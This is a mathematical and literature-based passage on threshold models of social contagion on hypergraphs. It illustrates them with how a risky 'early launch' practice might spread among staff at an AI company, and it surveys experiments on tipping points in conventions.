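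Passing the test means only that a cascade can happen. In one set of simulations, Chen and colleagues modeled 10,000 people in groups averaging three members. Once people belonged to more than about seven groups each, cascades became less frequent, but those that occurred still reached nearly everyone with a connection to the starter. Beyond about twelve groups each, cascades stopped because a single accepting group was too small a share of most people's groups. At a company in that middle range, many isolated early launches could fail before one spread through almost the whole staff.

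A practice that fails the test can still spread. *Interplay Between Network Heterogeneity and Activation Thresholds in Global Cascades* (2026) points out that a condition of this kind doesn't give the effect of starting with more adopters. The twelve-person lab fails the test, yet two starters can win over six more people. The test can be just as misleading for larger populations. Keating and colleagues calculate that with φ at 18%, θ at 10% and groups averaging three members, one person can start a cascade only if people belong to fewer than about eight groups on average. In Chen and colleagues' results for the same thresholds, a starting share of 0.1% raised that limit to about 10 groups, and a share of 1% raised it to about 24.

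Large groups were harder for cascades to overcome. Chen and colleagues swapped the two thresholds, put people in three groups on average, and looked for the largest average group size at which cascades still occurred. That size was about 9 when 0.1% of people were starters and only about 13 when 1% were.

### How many starters it takes

The groups of eight that failed the one-person test are a good case for calculating critical mass, the smallest starting share that sets off a cascade. Everyone still belongs to two groups, φ is still 50%, and the starters are scattered at random through a very large population.

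Let r be the starting share, and let w be the chance that a member met through a group is an adopter. That member may have been a starter, with probability r. Otherwise, with probability 1 − r, the member adopts if their other group accepts, since one group out of two is enough. Let g(w) be the chance that enough of the seven other people in that group are adopters. Then

w = r + (1 − r)g(w).

With θ at 25%, a group of eight needs two adopters. The chance that none of the seven others is an adopter is (1 − w)⁷, and the chance that exactly one is comes to 7w(1 − w)⁶. Subtracting both from 1 leaves the chance of two or more:

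g(w) = 1 − (1 − w)⁷ − 7w(1 − w)⁶.

With θ at 50%, the group needs four adopters, so the calculation also subtracts the chance of exactly two, 21w²(1 − w)⁵, and the chance of exactly three, 35w³(1 − w)⁴.

The easiest way to find the critical mass is to turn the equation round and ask which starting share would balance it at a given w:

r = (w − g(w)) / (1 − g(w)).

| Group threshold | w | g(w) | r |
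|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.0% | 0.20% | 0.80% |
| 25% | 2.0% | 0.79% | 1.22% |
| 25% | 2.8% | 1.50% | **1.32%** |
| 25% | 4.0% | 2.94% | 1.09% |
| 50% | 10.0% | 0.27% | 9.8% |
| 50% | 20.0% | 3.3% | 17.2% |
| 50% | 29.4% | 11.8% | **19.9%** |
| 50% | 40.0% | 29.0% | 15.5% |

In each half of the table, r rises to a peak and then falls. The peak is the critical mass. If the starting share is below it, adoption stops before reaching everyone. Above it, there is no balancing value of w short of 100%, so adoption continues until everyone has joined. Doubling θ, the group threshold, from 25% to 50% raises the critical mass about fifteenfold, from about 1.3% to about 20%.

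Calculus gives the peaks. For the lower threshold, the formula for r simplifies to 1 − 1/[(1 − w)⁵(1 + 6w)], which is highest, at 1.32%, when w = 1/36.

Someone who wasn't a starter stays out only if both of their groups fail to accept, so the final share of adopters is r + (1 − r)[1 − (1 − g(w))²]. When θ is 25%, about 4% of the population ends up launching early if the starting share is just under the critical mass, and everyone does if it is just over. When θ is 50%, the final share jumps from about 38% to 100% at the critical mass.

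Adoption may grow slowly at first in a population just past its critical mass. Suppose 1.5% of people adopt at the start, θ is 25%, and in each round every group and then every person reconsiders once. Adopters make up about 4% of the population after five rounds, 6% after ten, 16% after fifteen, 82% after eighteen and practically 100% after nineteen. Someone checking at the tenth round would see adoption rising by about half a percentage point a round, and might not guess that practically everyone would be launching early nine rounds later.

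The jump happens because separate chains of adoption meet in the same group. In groups of eight that need two adopters, a newly converted person can't bring in their other group alone. Someone else in it must have adopted through a different route. Keating and Hébert-Dufresne (2025), in *Loops, not groups*, isolated this effect in a related model built from pairs and groups of three, in which a second exposure within a group could carry extra weight. Cascade size jumped when the extra weight applied only to adopters who had entered the group by separate routes. When it applied only to exposures within a single chain, cascade size grew smoothly as the practice became more contagious, so having groups was not enough to produce a sudden change.

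Some thresholds produce no jump. Chen and colleagues found that the final share rose smoothly with the starting share when groups averaged four members and both thresholds were just above 50%. The jump returned when they lowered the group threshold to about a third. Where the rise is smooth, there is no critical mass to look for, and each additional starter adds a little to the final total.

### How a 10% minority could be enough

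Some studies suggest that about 10% of people can overturn an established convention, while others suggest it takes 30–40%. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues hypothesize that the larger figure applies to single groups and the smaller one to a population of overlapping groups. Adopters are unevenly spread, so the groups that happen to have many of them can accept the new convention and then bring in the other groups.

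In a group of eight, a threshold anywhere from 30% to 37.5% means three adopters. Repeating the calculation with three adopters gives a critical mass of about 8.3% of the whole population. At that starting share, the average group has fewer than one initial adopter, but about one group in 43 has three or more by chance. The practice could spread from these groups as their remaining members adopt it and carry it into their other groups, some of which already have two adopters and need only one more.

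The match with 10% is encouraging, but it depends on the choice of threshold. If the threshold is 40%, a group of eight needs four adopters, and the critical mass is again about 20%. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also used a somewhat different model, with lapses and groups of many sizes. The calculation shows that a local threshold above 30% is compatible with a global one below 10%, but it does not show that this is why the experiments differ.

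### Practices that outlast their causes

Finding out whether early launching would fade once the reasons for it had gone requires a rule that lets adopters lapse, such as the critical-mass rule. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues found an approximate solution of that rule for a simple case, and it came close to their simulations. In this case, everyone has the same number of individual contacts and belongs to one group that includes the whole population. An adopter can win over individual contacts at any time. The group has no effect until adopters reach its threshold, after which it adds pressure on everyone who has not adopted.

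Let y be the share of adopters, and suppose each person has five contacts, the threshold is 50%, and adopters lapse at a rate of 1. The spreading rate λ is the rate at which an adopter wins over a contact, and the group, once active, acts at the same rate λ. Then Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues' equation becomes

dy/dt = −y + λ(1 − y)(5y + G),

where G is 0 while y is below 50% and 1 once it reaches 50%. The first term counts people who stop launching early, and the second counts people who start.

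Both tipping points are the values of λ at which gains equal losses at 50% adoption, where losses are 0.5. When adoption is rising, the group isn't active yet, so gains are λ × 0.5 × 2.5, or 1.25λ, and the practice can reach 50% only if λ is at least 0.4. When adoption is falling, the group is still active, so gains are λ × 0.5 × 3.5, or 1.75λ, and the practice can stay above 50% until λ falls below about 0.29.

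Between those two values, the outcome depends on history. This is called hysteresis, and it means that an established practice survives under conditions in which it could not have become established. At λ = 0.35, a practice that started small settles at about 43% of the population, whereas one that has already passed 50% settles at about 58%. Suppose a rival's release makes advocates of early launching more persuasive for a few months, raising λ from 0.35 to 0.42. Adoption passes 50% and the group's pressure begins. When the rush ends and λ returns to 0.35, adoption at the company stays near 58% instead of falling back to 43%.

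Removing the cause of the change would not be enough to undo it. λ would have to fall below 0.29, and adoption would then drop only from 50% to about 30%, because people would still be persuading one another individually. The practice disappears entirely only when λ falls to 0.2 or below.

No AI company has a single group that influences all its staff equally, so these numbers are only an illustration. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of 10,000 people in groups of varied sizes. Over a range of spreading rates, a run that started with 1% of people as adopters settled at a different level of adoption from one that started with everyone as an adopter. They see this as a second possible reason for the conflicting experiments, since populations with identical thresholds can end up at different levels.

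Hysteresis may be harder to produce in practice than this suggests. *Group dynamics shape contagion onsets and multistable active phases under collective reinforcement* (Lamata-Otín, Malizia et al., 2026) adds movement between groups to the smooth rule. For groups of three whose members change very quickly, with adopters lapsing at a rate of 1, its formulas give take-off at λ = 0.5 however strongly adopters reinforce one another. If the exponent ν is 4, an established practice survives until λ falls to about 0.22, but if ν is 2, it collapses at 0.5, so there is no hysteresis.

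Lamata-Otín and colleagues used group sizes and rates of movement from records of real contact, including one from a high school, and found that sudden jumps required very strong reinforcement. Their data describe people who are almost always in one conversation at a time, whereas a member of a launch group may also belong to a serving team for years. Even so, their result is a good reason not to assume that an unsafe practice is locked in merely because it has lasted, since its original causes may still be present.

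### What the formulas assume

The critical-mass calculation assumes a population so large that chance averages out. In a company of 3,000 people, a critical mass of 1.3% is about 40 starters. If everyone belongs to two groups of eight, there are 750 groups, and only three or four are likely to contain two or more starters. Whether the practice takes off would depend heavily on who is in those few groups. For a company of this size, it makes more sense to simulate the process many times and report how often a cascade occurs than to quote 1.3% as a boundary.

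The calculation also assumes that people join groups at random and that two groups rarely share more than one member, so each group's adopters can be treated as independent of the next group's. The twelve-person lab violates the second assumption where it matters most, because the practice spreads from the serving team to the launch group only through the two people they share.

Keating and colleagues' continuous-time equations help show how much these simplifications matter. They give the share of adopters at every moment, while Chen and colleagues' equations give only the final share. Keating and colleagues' full equations track how many accepting groups each holdout belongs to and how many adopters each undecided group contains. They then reduced these to three equations with no detectable loss of accuracy. The three equations track the share of adopters, the chance that a holdout's group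 has accepted, and the chance that a member of an undecided group is an adopter. A cruder version that tracked only average adoption among people and average acceptance among groups didn't match their simulations well.

Keating and colleagues tried the three equations on the face-to-face contacts of 242 people at a French primary school, who formed 1,188 small groups. With 5% of people as starters, the predictions were close to simulations on the real groups but not exact. The match became excellent when they generated populations of 5,000 people with the same mix of group sizes and memberships but assigned people to groups at random. The error at the school therefore came from both its small size and the pattern of who shared groups with whom. They also tested a network of 57,501 computer scientists, grouped by the papers they had written together, which was large enough that size was not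 a problem. The predictions were again slightly off, and reassigning the scientists to papers at random removed the error. Like Iacopini and colleagues' runs on contact records, both tests used real groups but simulated adoption.

It is hard to say in general whether departures from random membership help a practice or hold it back. Using data from a primary school in Lyon, St-Onge and colleagues found that real membership patterns lowered the level at which adoption settled but did not seem to change the point at which it took off. *Optimality in group-driven social dynamics on hypergraphs* (2026) models pairs and groups of three. In that model, a contagion took off most easily when about half of the possible nesting was present. An analyst therefore can't correct the formula by adding a fixed allowance for overlap.

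Divisions within a company can matter even more. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues simulated two communities with different densities of groups and varied the number of groups that bridged them. With few bridges, the population could settle at several overall levels of adoption, depending on where adoption began, while with more bridges it alternated between periods of high and low adoption. If research and product staff share only a handful of groups, a single critical mass for the whole company may not be very useful. It would be better to calculate one for each side and then check whether the people who connect them can spread the practice from one to the other.

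The formulas also assume that group membership is fixed. Lamata-Otín and colleagues found that some movement between groups can help a practice spread, but too much can hinder it. In groups of three with ν at 4, a practice took off most easily when people changed groups about twice as often as adopters lapsed. With faster movement, people didn't stay together long enough to reinforce one another. For people who belonged to several groups at once, this best rate was lower or didn't exist, in which case any additional movement made take-off harder. An analyst modelling a company that reorganises every few months therefore needs to know how long people stay in a group as well as which groups they belong to.

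## Where person-to-person reasoning misleads, and where it is enough

People often picture a habit passing between colleagues the way a cold does. For early launches, this leads to seemingly obvious expectations, such as that a well-connected person will carry the practice into a new team. The twelve-person lab is small enough to check them. In the earlier run, with a group threshold of 40% and a personal threshold of 50%, persons 1 and 2 started the practice, and it stopped at eight adopters without spreading through research.

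### One well-connected person

Person 8 has more neighbours than anyone else in the lab and is the only connection between research and the other groups. If one adopter were enough to spread early launching, the rest of the research team could pick it up from person 8. In the earlier run, person 8 did adopt it, but the rest of the team did not, because one adopter was too few.

Suppose person 12 leaves, and person 7 takes the empty place in research while staying in the launch group. Persons 7 and 8 adopt along with the rest of the launch group, and the two of them make up 40% of the research team. Persons 9, 10 and 11 follow, so all eleven remaining staff launch early. This happens because the two groups now share two people, which is the number of adopters research needs, and not because anyone has become more persuasive. Centola and Macy reached a similar conclusion about ordinary networks,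 finding that complex contagions depend mainly on how wide the bridges between communities are, not just on how far those bridges reach.

Extra connections can even stop person 8 from adopting. Suppose persons 8, 11 and 12 in the original lab also form a planning committee. Person 8 now belongs to three groups, and only the launch group accepts early launching. One group in three is below the personal threshold of 50%, so person 8 keeps waiting for the tests, and the lab ends with seven adopters instead of eight.

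A bridge may also work in only one direction. Tschofenig and Guilbeault (2025), in *Emergent Directedness in Social Contagion*, found this in simulations where every tie was mutual and everyone had equal influence. Suppose each person adopts a practice, such as launching early, once two neighbours have adopted it, and everyone knows all their own teammates. Product engineers P and Q both know researcher X, and Q also knows researcher Y. If all of product adopts first, X follows because of P and Q, Y follows because of Q and X, and then the rest of research adopts. The practice can also spread from research to product. Now replace the link between Q and Y with one between Y and a third product engineer, R. The practice can still spread from product to research, because X knows P and Q, and Y knows R and X. But if research adopts first, nobody in product follows, because P, Q and R each know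 only one adopter.

Tschofenig and Guilbeault found that this asymmetry grew as people required more reinforcement. Contagions that needed a lot of reinforcement tended to spread from the edge of the network towards its best-connected members, whereas simpler ones spread outwards. Groups can also produce one-way bridges. If the research team had eight members, including persons 7 and 8, it would need four adopters, and only two could come from the launch group. The practice could still spread from the research team to the launch group, where two adopters are enough.

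### More contact between teams

Managers often invite someone from one team to another team's meetings to help good ideas spread, but when groups adopt by threshold, this can stop a practice from spreading. In an ordinary disease model, adding contacts can only help a contagion. Suppose person 9, a researcher, joins the launch group in the original lab. This adds four links to the projected graph and removes none, but a sixth member lowers the adopters' share of the group, just as a cautious new hire would. Persons 4 and 5 are now only a third of the launch group, so it does not accept the practice, which stops at five adopters.

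If the threshold θ were 33%, two adopters out of six would still be enough for a group to accept the practice. Person 9 would then adopt with the rest of the launch group, join person 8 as the second adopter in research, and help spread the practice to all twelve people. The same invitation can therefore limit early launching to five people or extend it to everyone, depending on a difference in θ that a staff survey might not detect.

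Who joins also matters. If person 1 had joined the launch group instead of person 9, three of its six members would have been adopters once persons 4 and 5 adopted, and the group would have accepted.

### Knowing who knows whom

An analyst may need more than a full map of working relationships. In one example, five people all know one another: Iris, Amir, Bea, Carl and Dora. Both thresholds are 50%, and Amir and Bea launch early.

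If the five form a single team, adopters make up 40% of it, so the team does not accept the practice, which stays with Amir and Bea.

Suppose instead that Iris, Amir and Bea form one trio and Iris, Carl and Dora form another. Amir and Bea also each work in one pair with Carl and another with Dora. All five still know one another, so the projected graph is the same. Amir and Bea, the first adopters, make up two thirds of the first trio, so it accepts, which means half of Iris's groups accept. Each of the four pairs is half adopters, so all four accept too. Carl and Dora each belong to two of these pairs and to the second trio, so two of the three groups each belongs to accept. Iris, Carl and Dora all adopt, and the whole network launches early.

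The choice of starters also matters. In the arrangement with trios and pairs, Carl and Dora would also win over everyone, but any other two starters would convince nobody. But at a threshold of 50%, the pooled rule predicts that everyone will adopt, whichever two people start and however the five are grouped.

Weighting each link by the number of groups two people share sometimes helps, but not always. Cozzo (2026), in *Neither graphs nor hypergraphs*, uses two ways of arranging six people into four trios. With the people relabelled U to Z, the trios are:

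| Arrangement | Trios |
|---|---|
| First | UVW, UXY, VXZ, WYZ |
| Second | UVX, UWY, VWZ, XYZ |

In both arrangements, U and Z never meet, nor do V and Y, or W and X. Every other pair shares exactly one trio, so even the weighted networks are identical. Under the two-threshold rule, suppose a trio accepts once two of its members adopt, a person adopts once half their groups accept, and V and W are the starters. V and W share a trio with U in the first arrangement and with Z in the second, so that third member adopts and the spread then stops. An analyst with only the weighted network could predict the total number of adopters but could not tell whether U or Z would be the third.

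### A slow start

A practice that only a few people have taken up after several months may well not be catching on, but its slow growth is weak evidence of that.

The earlier population is a good test. It is divided into groups of eight, each group needs two adopters, and the critical mass is 1.32%. If 0.1% of people start as adopters, about 0.104% end up as adopters. If 1% start as adopters, the share grows to about 1.75%.

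Under a pure threshold, where every group needs at least two adopters before its other members adopt, a vanishingly small start never takes hold because starters rarely share a group. Let r be the starting share. A starter has fourteen colleagues across two groups, so the chance that one of them is also a starter is about 14r. When two starters share a group, they win over its six other members, or three each. Each starter therefore wins over an average of about 42r people in the first round. At a starting share of 0.1%, that is roughly four converts for every hundred starters. The number of converts per starter shrinks towards zero as r does, whereas in a disease model each early case can be expected to infect the same number of people however rare the disease is.

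The earlier run with a starting share of 1.5% reached everyone, but only after a long quiet period. When 2.8% of the people someone meets through a group are adopters, one more round raises that figure by only 0.18 percentage points. Once the figure reaches 10%, a round adds more than six points, because many more groups contain one adopter and need only one more. If the starting share is 1.35%, the slowest round adds 0.03 points, and the quiet period lasts more than twice as long.

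Adoption that starts at a 1.30% share levels off at about 3.5%. For many rounds it would be hard to tell apart from adoption that starts at 1.35% and eventually reaches everyone. Growth slows at first in both cases, so a falling rate of new adoptions isn't reassuring. The number of groups one adopter short of their threshold would probably be a better warning than the total number of adopters.

### The dispute over distant contacts

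Much of the research on complex contagion concerns long ties, which connect people who are otherwise far apart in a network. An engineer's friendship with someone at a rival company might be one. In 1973 Granovetter argued that "whatever is to be diffused" travels further through such ties, because close friends mostly know the same people. Centola and Macy accepted this for news and disease but argued that it fails for behaviour that people adopt only after exposure to several sources, since a long tie usually supplies only one.

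A circle of 10,000 people, each linked to the two nearest people on either side, illustrates the difference between person-to-person and group-threshold spread. Suppose a person adopts a practice once two neighbours have adopted it, and two people next to each other start. At each step, the next person on each side of the adopters gains a second adopting neighbour, so the practice reaches everyone in 4,999 steps. If random links replaced the links between people two places apart, a disease would spread much faster, but the practice would almost certainly stop. The next person along the circle would have only one adopting neighbour, and the starters' random links would lead to people scattered around the circle, who are unlikely to have a second.

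*Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (Eckles, Mossel and colleagues, 2018) changes one assumption by giving a person with a single adopting neighbour a small chance of adopting at each step. The block of adopters can then spread slowly along the circle. If the block has L people, each with two random links on average, then roughly 2L²/n people elsewhere know two of its members, where n is the size of the population. In a population of 10,000, ten adopters give 0.02 such people. With 100 adopters there are two, and the practice begins to appear in distant parts of the circle. Each new cluster can then grow too, which is another way for a long quiet period to end in rapid growth.

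Eckles and colleagues proved that in large populations, a practice spreads faster on the network with random links as long as q is well above 1/√n, which is 1% for 10,000 people. If people need three adopting neighbours, the corresponding figure is n^(−1/3), or about 4.6%, so higher thresholds require more of these chance adoptions. When q is very small, replacing local links with random ones still slows the spread, as Centola and Macy claimed.

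The reversal also requires adopters to persist. In Centola and Macy's version with random adoption, people reconsidered at every step regardless of their earlier choices, so anyone who adopted because of one neighbour was likely to drop the practice before it could spread. Eckles and colleagues found that long ties still help if adopters rarely drop the practice. They point out that field studies, including some that support complex contagion, find a substantial chance of adoption after contact with just one adopter. When they simulated their rule on hundreds of real social networks, adding random links sped up the spread more than adding links between friends of friends.

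The later paper *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off* (Wan, Riedl and Lazer, 2024) treats the disagreement as a trade-off. In its model, each contact with an adopter gives a person a base chance of adopting, which rises once they have met enough different adopters. Random links reach more people, while clustered links give each person more reinforcement. Suppose everyone has six neighbours, three connected people adopt first, and the chance rises to 80% at the third adopter. In a random network, these three reach 14 people, but each of the 14 meets only one adopter. On a circle where the three sit side by side, they reach only six people, two of whom meet all three. In both networks, the expected number of new adopters in the first step depends on the base chance.

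| Base chance of adoption | Random network | Clustered circle |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| 40% | 5.6 | 3.9 |

Wan and colleagues simulated the whole process over the full range of both chances. Even under the conditions most favourable to clustering, clustered networks beat random ones by a 5% margin in only 22% of the range. The advantage shrank further when adopters stayed influential for longer, when people had more neighbours, or when reinforcement required more adopters.

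These results change the answer about person 8. Suppose that while person 8 is the only adopter in research, each of the other four members has a 2% chance per week of trying an early launch anyway, perhaps under deadline pressure. The average wait for a second adopter is about 13 weeks, and the chance of getting one within a year is over 98%. Research then meets its threshold and accepts the practice. So the prediction that person 8 cannot tip research is fair for the next few weeks but poor for the next year, unless person 8 gives up the practice first. Centola and Macy's conclusion is safest for practices that almost nobody would try on one colleague's example. Early launching probably isn't one of them, since a single person under pressure can sign off on a release without first seeing several others do it.

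### Whether the groups are needed at all

In *Graphs are maximally expressive for higher-order interactions*, Peixoto, Peel and colleagues (2026) object to the common claim that ordinary networks can represent only pairwise influence. They argue that a link means only that one person's behaviour may depend on another's, and that the rule for turning neighbours' behaviour into a decision can be as complicated as the modeller likes.

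Peixoto and colleagues regard hypergraph models as a special case of network models, because network rules can reproduce group thresholds and can also describe influence that fits no set of groups. In the lab, person 8 adopts if at least two of persons 4, 5, 6 and 7 have adopted, or if at least two of persons 9, 10, 11 and 12 have. An ordinary network model can include this rule, which gives exactly the same result as the two-threshold model. A modeller could write a similar rule for everyone else. Network rules could also make person 8 respond to persons 4 and 9 jointly, without person 4 responding jointly to persons 8 and 9, or person 9 to persons 4 and 8. Peixoto and colleagues add that a modeller can keep the groups visible by giving all the links from one group the same colour.

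They also argue that sudden jumps in adoption are not evidence of group influence. The groups-of-eight population provides a striking illustration. Take an ordinary random network in which everyone has eight neighbours and adopts once two of them have. The equation that Peixoto and colleagues give for such networks then becomes

R = r + (1 − r)[1 − (1 − R)⁷ − 7R(1 − R)⁶],

where r is the starting share and R is the chance that a neighbour is an adopter. Apart from using R instead of w, it is the same equation as the one for groups of eight that need two adopters. The critical mass is again 1.32%, although this network contains no groups. If adoption at a company suddenly jumped after a slow start, an analyst could not tell from the jump alone which of these two models was right. The matching network isn't the projected graph, however. In the projected graph of the grouped population, everyone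 has 14 neighbours, not eight.

Critics accept most of the mathematics but question what follows from it. According to Cozzo, Giulio Burgio argues in a reply that a model can express a group's influence without keeping it explicit, and that a model should separate its structure from its rule. Rommens, Traversa and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond expressiveness in pairwise and higher-order models*, show that the information about groups moves into the rule when a modeller switches to a network. Person 8's rule, for example, contains two lists of names, one for the other members of the launch group and one for the other members of the research team.

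Redrawing the model doesn't make the influence pairwise. Person 8 adopts if persons 4 and 5 both have, but not if only one of them has. No sum of separate contributions from persons 4 and 5 can produce this, since each contribution would have to be zero. Rommens and colleagues prove that the number of people whose behaviour must be considered jointly is the same in every exact version of a model. The versions can still differ in length. Listing a nine-person launch team as a group takes nine names, while listing its 36 pairs takes 72.

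*Graphs as focal interaction systems in higher-order dynamics* (Moutuou, 2026) draws a similar distinction between reproducing what people do and representing how they interact. Either kind of model will do if only the outcome matters, but a hypergraph directly records which meeting took place and who attended. *On the equivalence between nonlinear graph-based dynamics and linear dynamics* (Lucas Lacasa, 2026) shows that the translation also works in reverse, so a nonlinear rule on an ordinary network can be read as a simpler, linear rule on a higher-order structure.

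Llabrés and colleagues map their group models exactly onto a network model with weighted links. In the group models, a person picks one of their groups at random and switches behaviour with a probability that depends on how many of the group's other members do the opposite. In the equivalent network model, the person picks one neighbour and copies them, and the weight of a link is the chance of picking that neighbour. If the chance of switching equals the share of other members who do the opposite, person 8 gives each of eight neighbours a fixed weight of 1/8.

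With a threshold, the weights change as people adopt. Suppose person 8 switches only if at least half of the chosen group's other members are doing the opposite. While person 4 is the only adopter, the weight of person 8's link to person 4 is zero. When person 5 also adopts, the weight rises to 1/4, although nothing has happened between persons 4 and 8. The analyst can't calculate the new weight without knowing that persons 4, 5 and 8 share a group, which the network was supposed to make unnecessary.

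The mapping does not cover the two-threshold rule, under which people weigh all their groups together and never switch back. Arenas, Battiston and Gabrielli (2026), in *When higher-order interactions matter*, note that the mapping cannot cover rules in which a whole group changes at once. This also excludes the critical-mass rule.

For models in which each person responds to one randomly chosen group, Cozzo proves how much an analyst needs to know about group structure under different adoption rules. Suppose three people form either one trio or three separate pairs, and one of them is an adopter. If the chance of adopting equals the share of adopters among the others in the chosen group, each non-adopter has a 50% chance in either arrangement. If it equals the square of that share, the chance is 25% in the trio but still 50% in the pairs. If adoption requires more than half of the others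 to be adopters, it is impossible in the trio but has a 50% chance in the pairs. Under the proportional rule, the analyst needs only fixed weighted links between people. A threshold rule generally requires a record of which colleagues appear together in each person's groups, kept separately for each group size, because two adopters may be enough in a team of five but not in a team of nine.

For someone studying an AI company, the choice between a network and a hypergraph therefore matters less than the dispute suggests. Peixoto and colleagues are right that a network can reproduce the group model and that a jump in adoption does not prove that group effects caused it. But if staff do respond to group thresholds, an analyst needs to know who belongs to which team, whether that information goes into the map or the rule.

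### When an ordinary network is enough

In some cases groups make no difference, and the analyst can leave them out. People usually need to hear news from only one source, so it will reach everyone connected to the person who starts it, whichever groups they share. If all groups are pairs and one adopter is enough for a pair to accept, the two-threshold rule is the same as Watts's network rule. If influence is proportional to the share of adopters, fixed weighted links are enough. On the random hypergraphs that Llabrés and colleagues simulated, such a contagion followed the same overall course even without the weights.

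For practices with group thresholds, the best test is to run both models and compare their answers to the question at hand. In the twelve-person lab, when persons 1 and 2 start, a pooled threshold of 40% on the projected graph gives the same eight adopters as the two-threshold rule. The two rules agree for 65 of the 66 possible pairs of starters. The exception is persons 6 and 7, who make up 40% of the launch group. Under the two-threshold rule, that group accepts and the practice reaches eight people. Under the pooled rule, they convince nobody, because the other three members of the launch group have too many neighbours elsewhere who have not adopted the practice.

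The network's 65 matches out of 66 hold only while people stay in their present groups, although an analyst who saw them might reasonably settle for the network. The next table gives the final number of adopters after each of the changes considered earlier, again with persons 1 and 2 as starters.

| Change to the lab | Two-threshold rule | Pooled rule at 35% | Pooled rule at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
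| No change | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Person 7 takes person 12's place in research | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Persons 8, 11 and 12 form a committee | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Person 9 joins the launch group | 5 | 12 | 3 |

The committee's members already know one another, so it adds no links to the projected graph and the pooled rule's prediction stays the same. Adding person 9 to the launch group causes a worse problem. Pooled thresholds of 35% and 40% both fit the original lab perfectly, but one predicts that the practice will reach everyone and the other that it will stop at three people. Neither matches the two-threshold rule, which produces five adopters. A network model that fits past adoption may therefore predict the effects of a reorganisation poorly.

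The comparison should also cover every threshold that the evidence leaves open. If a survey puts θ somewhere between 30% and 40%, the two-threshold rule predicts either twelve adopters or five after person 9 joins, depending on θ. Better records of who belongs to which group will not show which prediction is right until someone measures θ more precisely.

How closely a pairwise model must match a group model depends on the question. Arenas and colleagues describe a study of epidemics in which a fixed adjustment to the infection rate let a pairwise model closely reproduce the long-run level of infection in a group model, but not the path to it. That might be enough to estimate how many engineers will eventually launch early, but not to predict whether they will do so before the next release. Llabrés and colleagues found that when people belonged to many overlapping groups, a nonlinear rule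 on the projected network reproduced the main overall trends. An ordinary network is enough if it gives the same answer as the group model for every plausible threshold, set of starters and change in membership that the analyst cares about; otherwise, the analyst needs the membership lists.

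## Setting the thresholds from experiments and workplace studies

The calculations so far have treated the group threshold θ as known, but for a real launch team someone would have to estimate it. The estimate matters a great deal because, in groups of eight, moving θ from 25% to 50% raised the critical mass from about 1.3% of the population to about 20%. Researchers have watched minorities overturn conventions in the laboratory and have tracked coupons, farming methods and misconduct in the field, but most of what they measured isn't quite θ.

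### What would count as a measurement

To measure a group threshold directly, a researcher needs many groups that actually make decisions together and must control how many adopters each one contains. Suppose the researcher randomly assigns between zero and four adopters to each of 100 nine-person teams. If the other members rarely follow two adopters but usually follow three, θ is above 22% and no higher than 33%. Repeating the experiment with 18-person teams would show whether the threshold is a share or a fixed number, since a share of one third would now require six adopters and a fixed number would still require three.

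Differences between teams complicate this, because a mix of sharp thresholds can average out to what looks like a gradual response, just as it can among the members of a single team. Testing the same team at several levels would help, but a team changes once it has launched early. The members should also belong to no other group, because otherwise the researcher can't tell whether the team hasn't accepted the practice or its members are holding out because of their other teams.

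None of the studies below meets all of these conditions. Some come close on one or two of them.

### A quarter of the population

The best-known threshold, 25%, comes from an experiment on naming in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018). The researchers recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten communities of 20 to 30. In each round, participants were paired at random, and both partners saw the same photograph of a face and typed a name for it. A match earned ten cents and a mismatch cost ten. Participants saw only their partner's answer and didn't know how large the community was. Every community soon settled on one name. A committed minority of the researchers' confederates then began typing a different name and never switched.

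In the five communities where confederates made up less than 25%, an average of 6% of the other participants were using the new name at the end. The largest minority that failed to establish the new name was 21%. In the five communities where confederates made up 25% or more, most of the other participants adopted the new name, including 72% to 100% of them where the minority was between 25% and 27%. In one pair of communities, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

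The 25% is a critical mass for a population, which is an outcome of the contagion, whereas θ is part of the rule that produces the outcome, so 25% can't simply be used as θ. The participants also met in pairs, so the experiment doesn't directly show how a whole team responds to the adopters in it.

A committed minority can tip a population even when it is much smaller than the share of people each person needs to hear using the new name before switching. In the model in Centola and colleagues' supplementary materials, a person uses whichever name they have heard most often in their last 12 or so meetings, a rule that correctly predicted about 80% of participants' choices. Each person therefore switches only after hearing the new name in most of their recent meetings, yet the population tips when about 24% are committed to it. This is possible because some people hear the new name unusually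 often by chance. If a quarter of the population is committed and everyone else still uses the old name, about 1.4% of runs of 12 meetings contain seven or more uses of the new one. At 15% committed, the figure is about 0.07%. Anyone who has such a run starts using the new name too, which makes similar runs more likely for others.

In the model, the tipping point also rises with memory, from a little over 10% if people remember only four meetings to about 40% if they remember 100. A minority of under 10% is enough if the new name pays twice as much as the old one. Centola and colleagues say that 25% isn't a universal value.

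An analyst can still use the experiment by treating each online community as one group and ignoring how influence travelled inside it. Groups of 20 to 30 people with no boss and no attachment to the old convention then have a threshold somewhere between 21% and 25%. A launch team has bosses and is attached to its existing conventions, so its threshold is probably higher.

### When standing out is costly

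*Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020) gave participants preferences that changed during the experiment, whereas nobody in the naming experiment had a reason to prefer one name. The participants, 1,020 students in San Diego, formed 54 small societies, usually of 20 people. They met in random pairs and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, so blue became the norm. Then people's payoffs shifted one by one to favour green, until the whole society would have been better off switching to green.

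A penalty for failing to match one's partner held them back, and it grew with the number of people in the society who were choosing the other colour. People met in pairs, but the pressure on them came from the whole group, so this design is closer to a group threshold than the naming game is.

Let b be the net benefit of choosing the colour one prefers and p the largest possible penalty. Andreoni and colleagues calculate that conforming stops paying once the share of people who have left the norm reaches

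0.5 − 0.5 × b/p.

The experimenters then varied this share by changing the payoffs. At 43%, none of six societies changed. At 30%, all six did, and at 23%, five of six did.

The formula for an individual's threshold shows why a few percentage points had such an effect. It replaces b/p with (1 + γ)b/p, where γ is the number of rounds by which the person expects their own switch to speed up the change. Someone will go first only if their threshold is zero or less. When the group's tipping point is 43%, b/p is 0.14, so a person will go first only if they expect to speed up the change by more than six rounds. When the tipping point is 30%, b/p is 0.4, and one and a half rounds are enough. A team might therefore keep a norm that nearly all its members dislike, because nobody thinks their own switch would achieve much.

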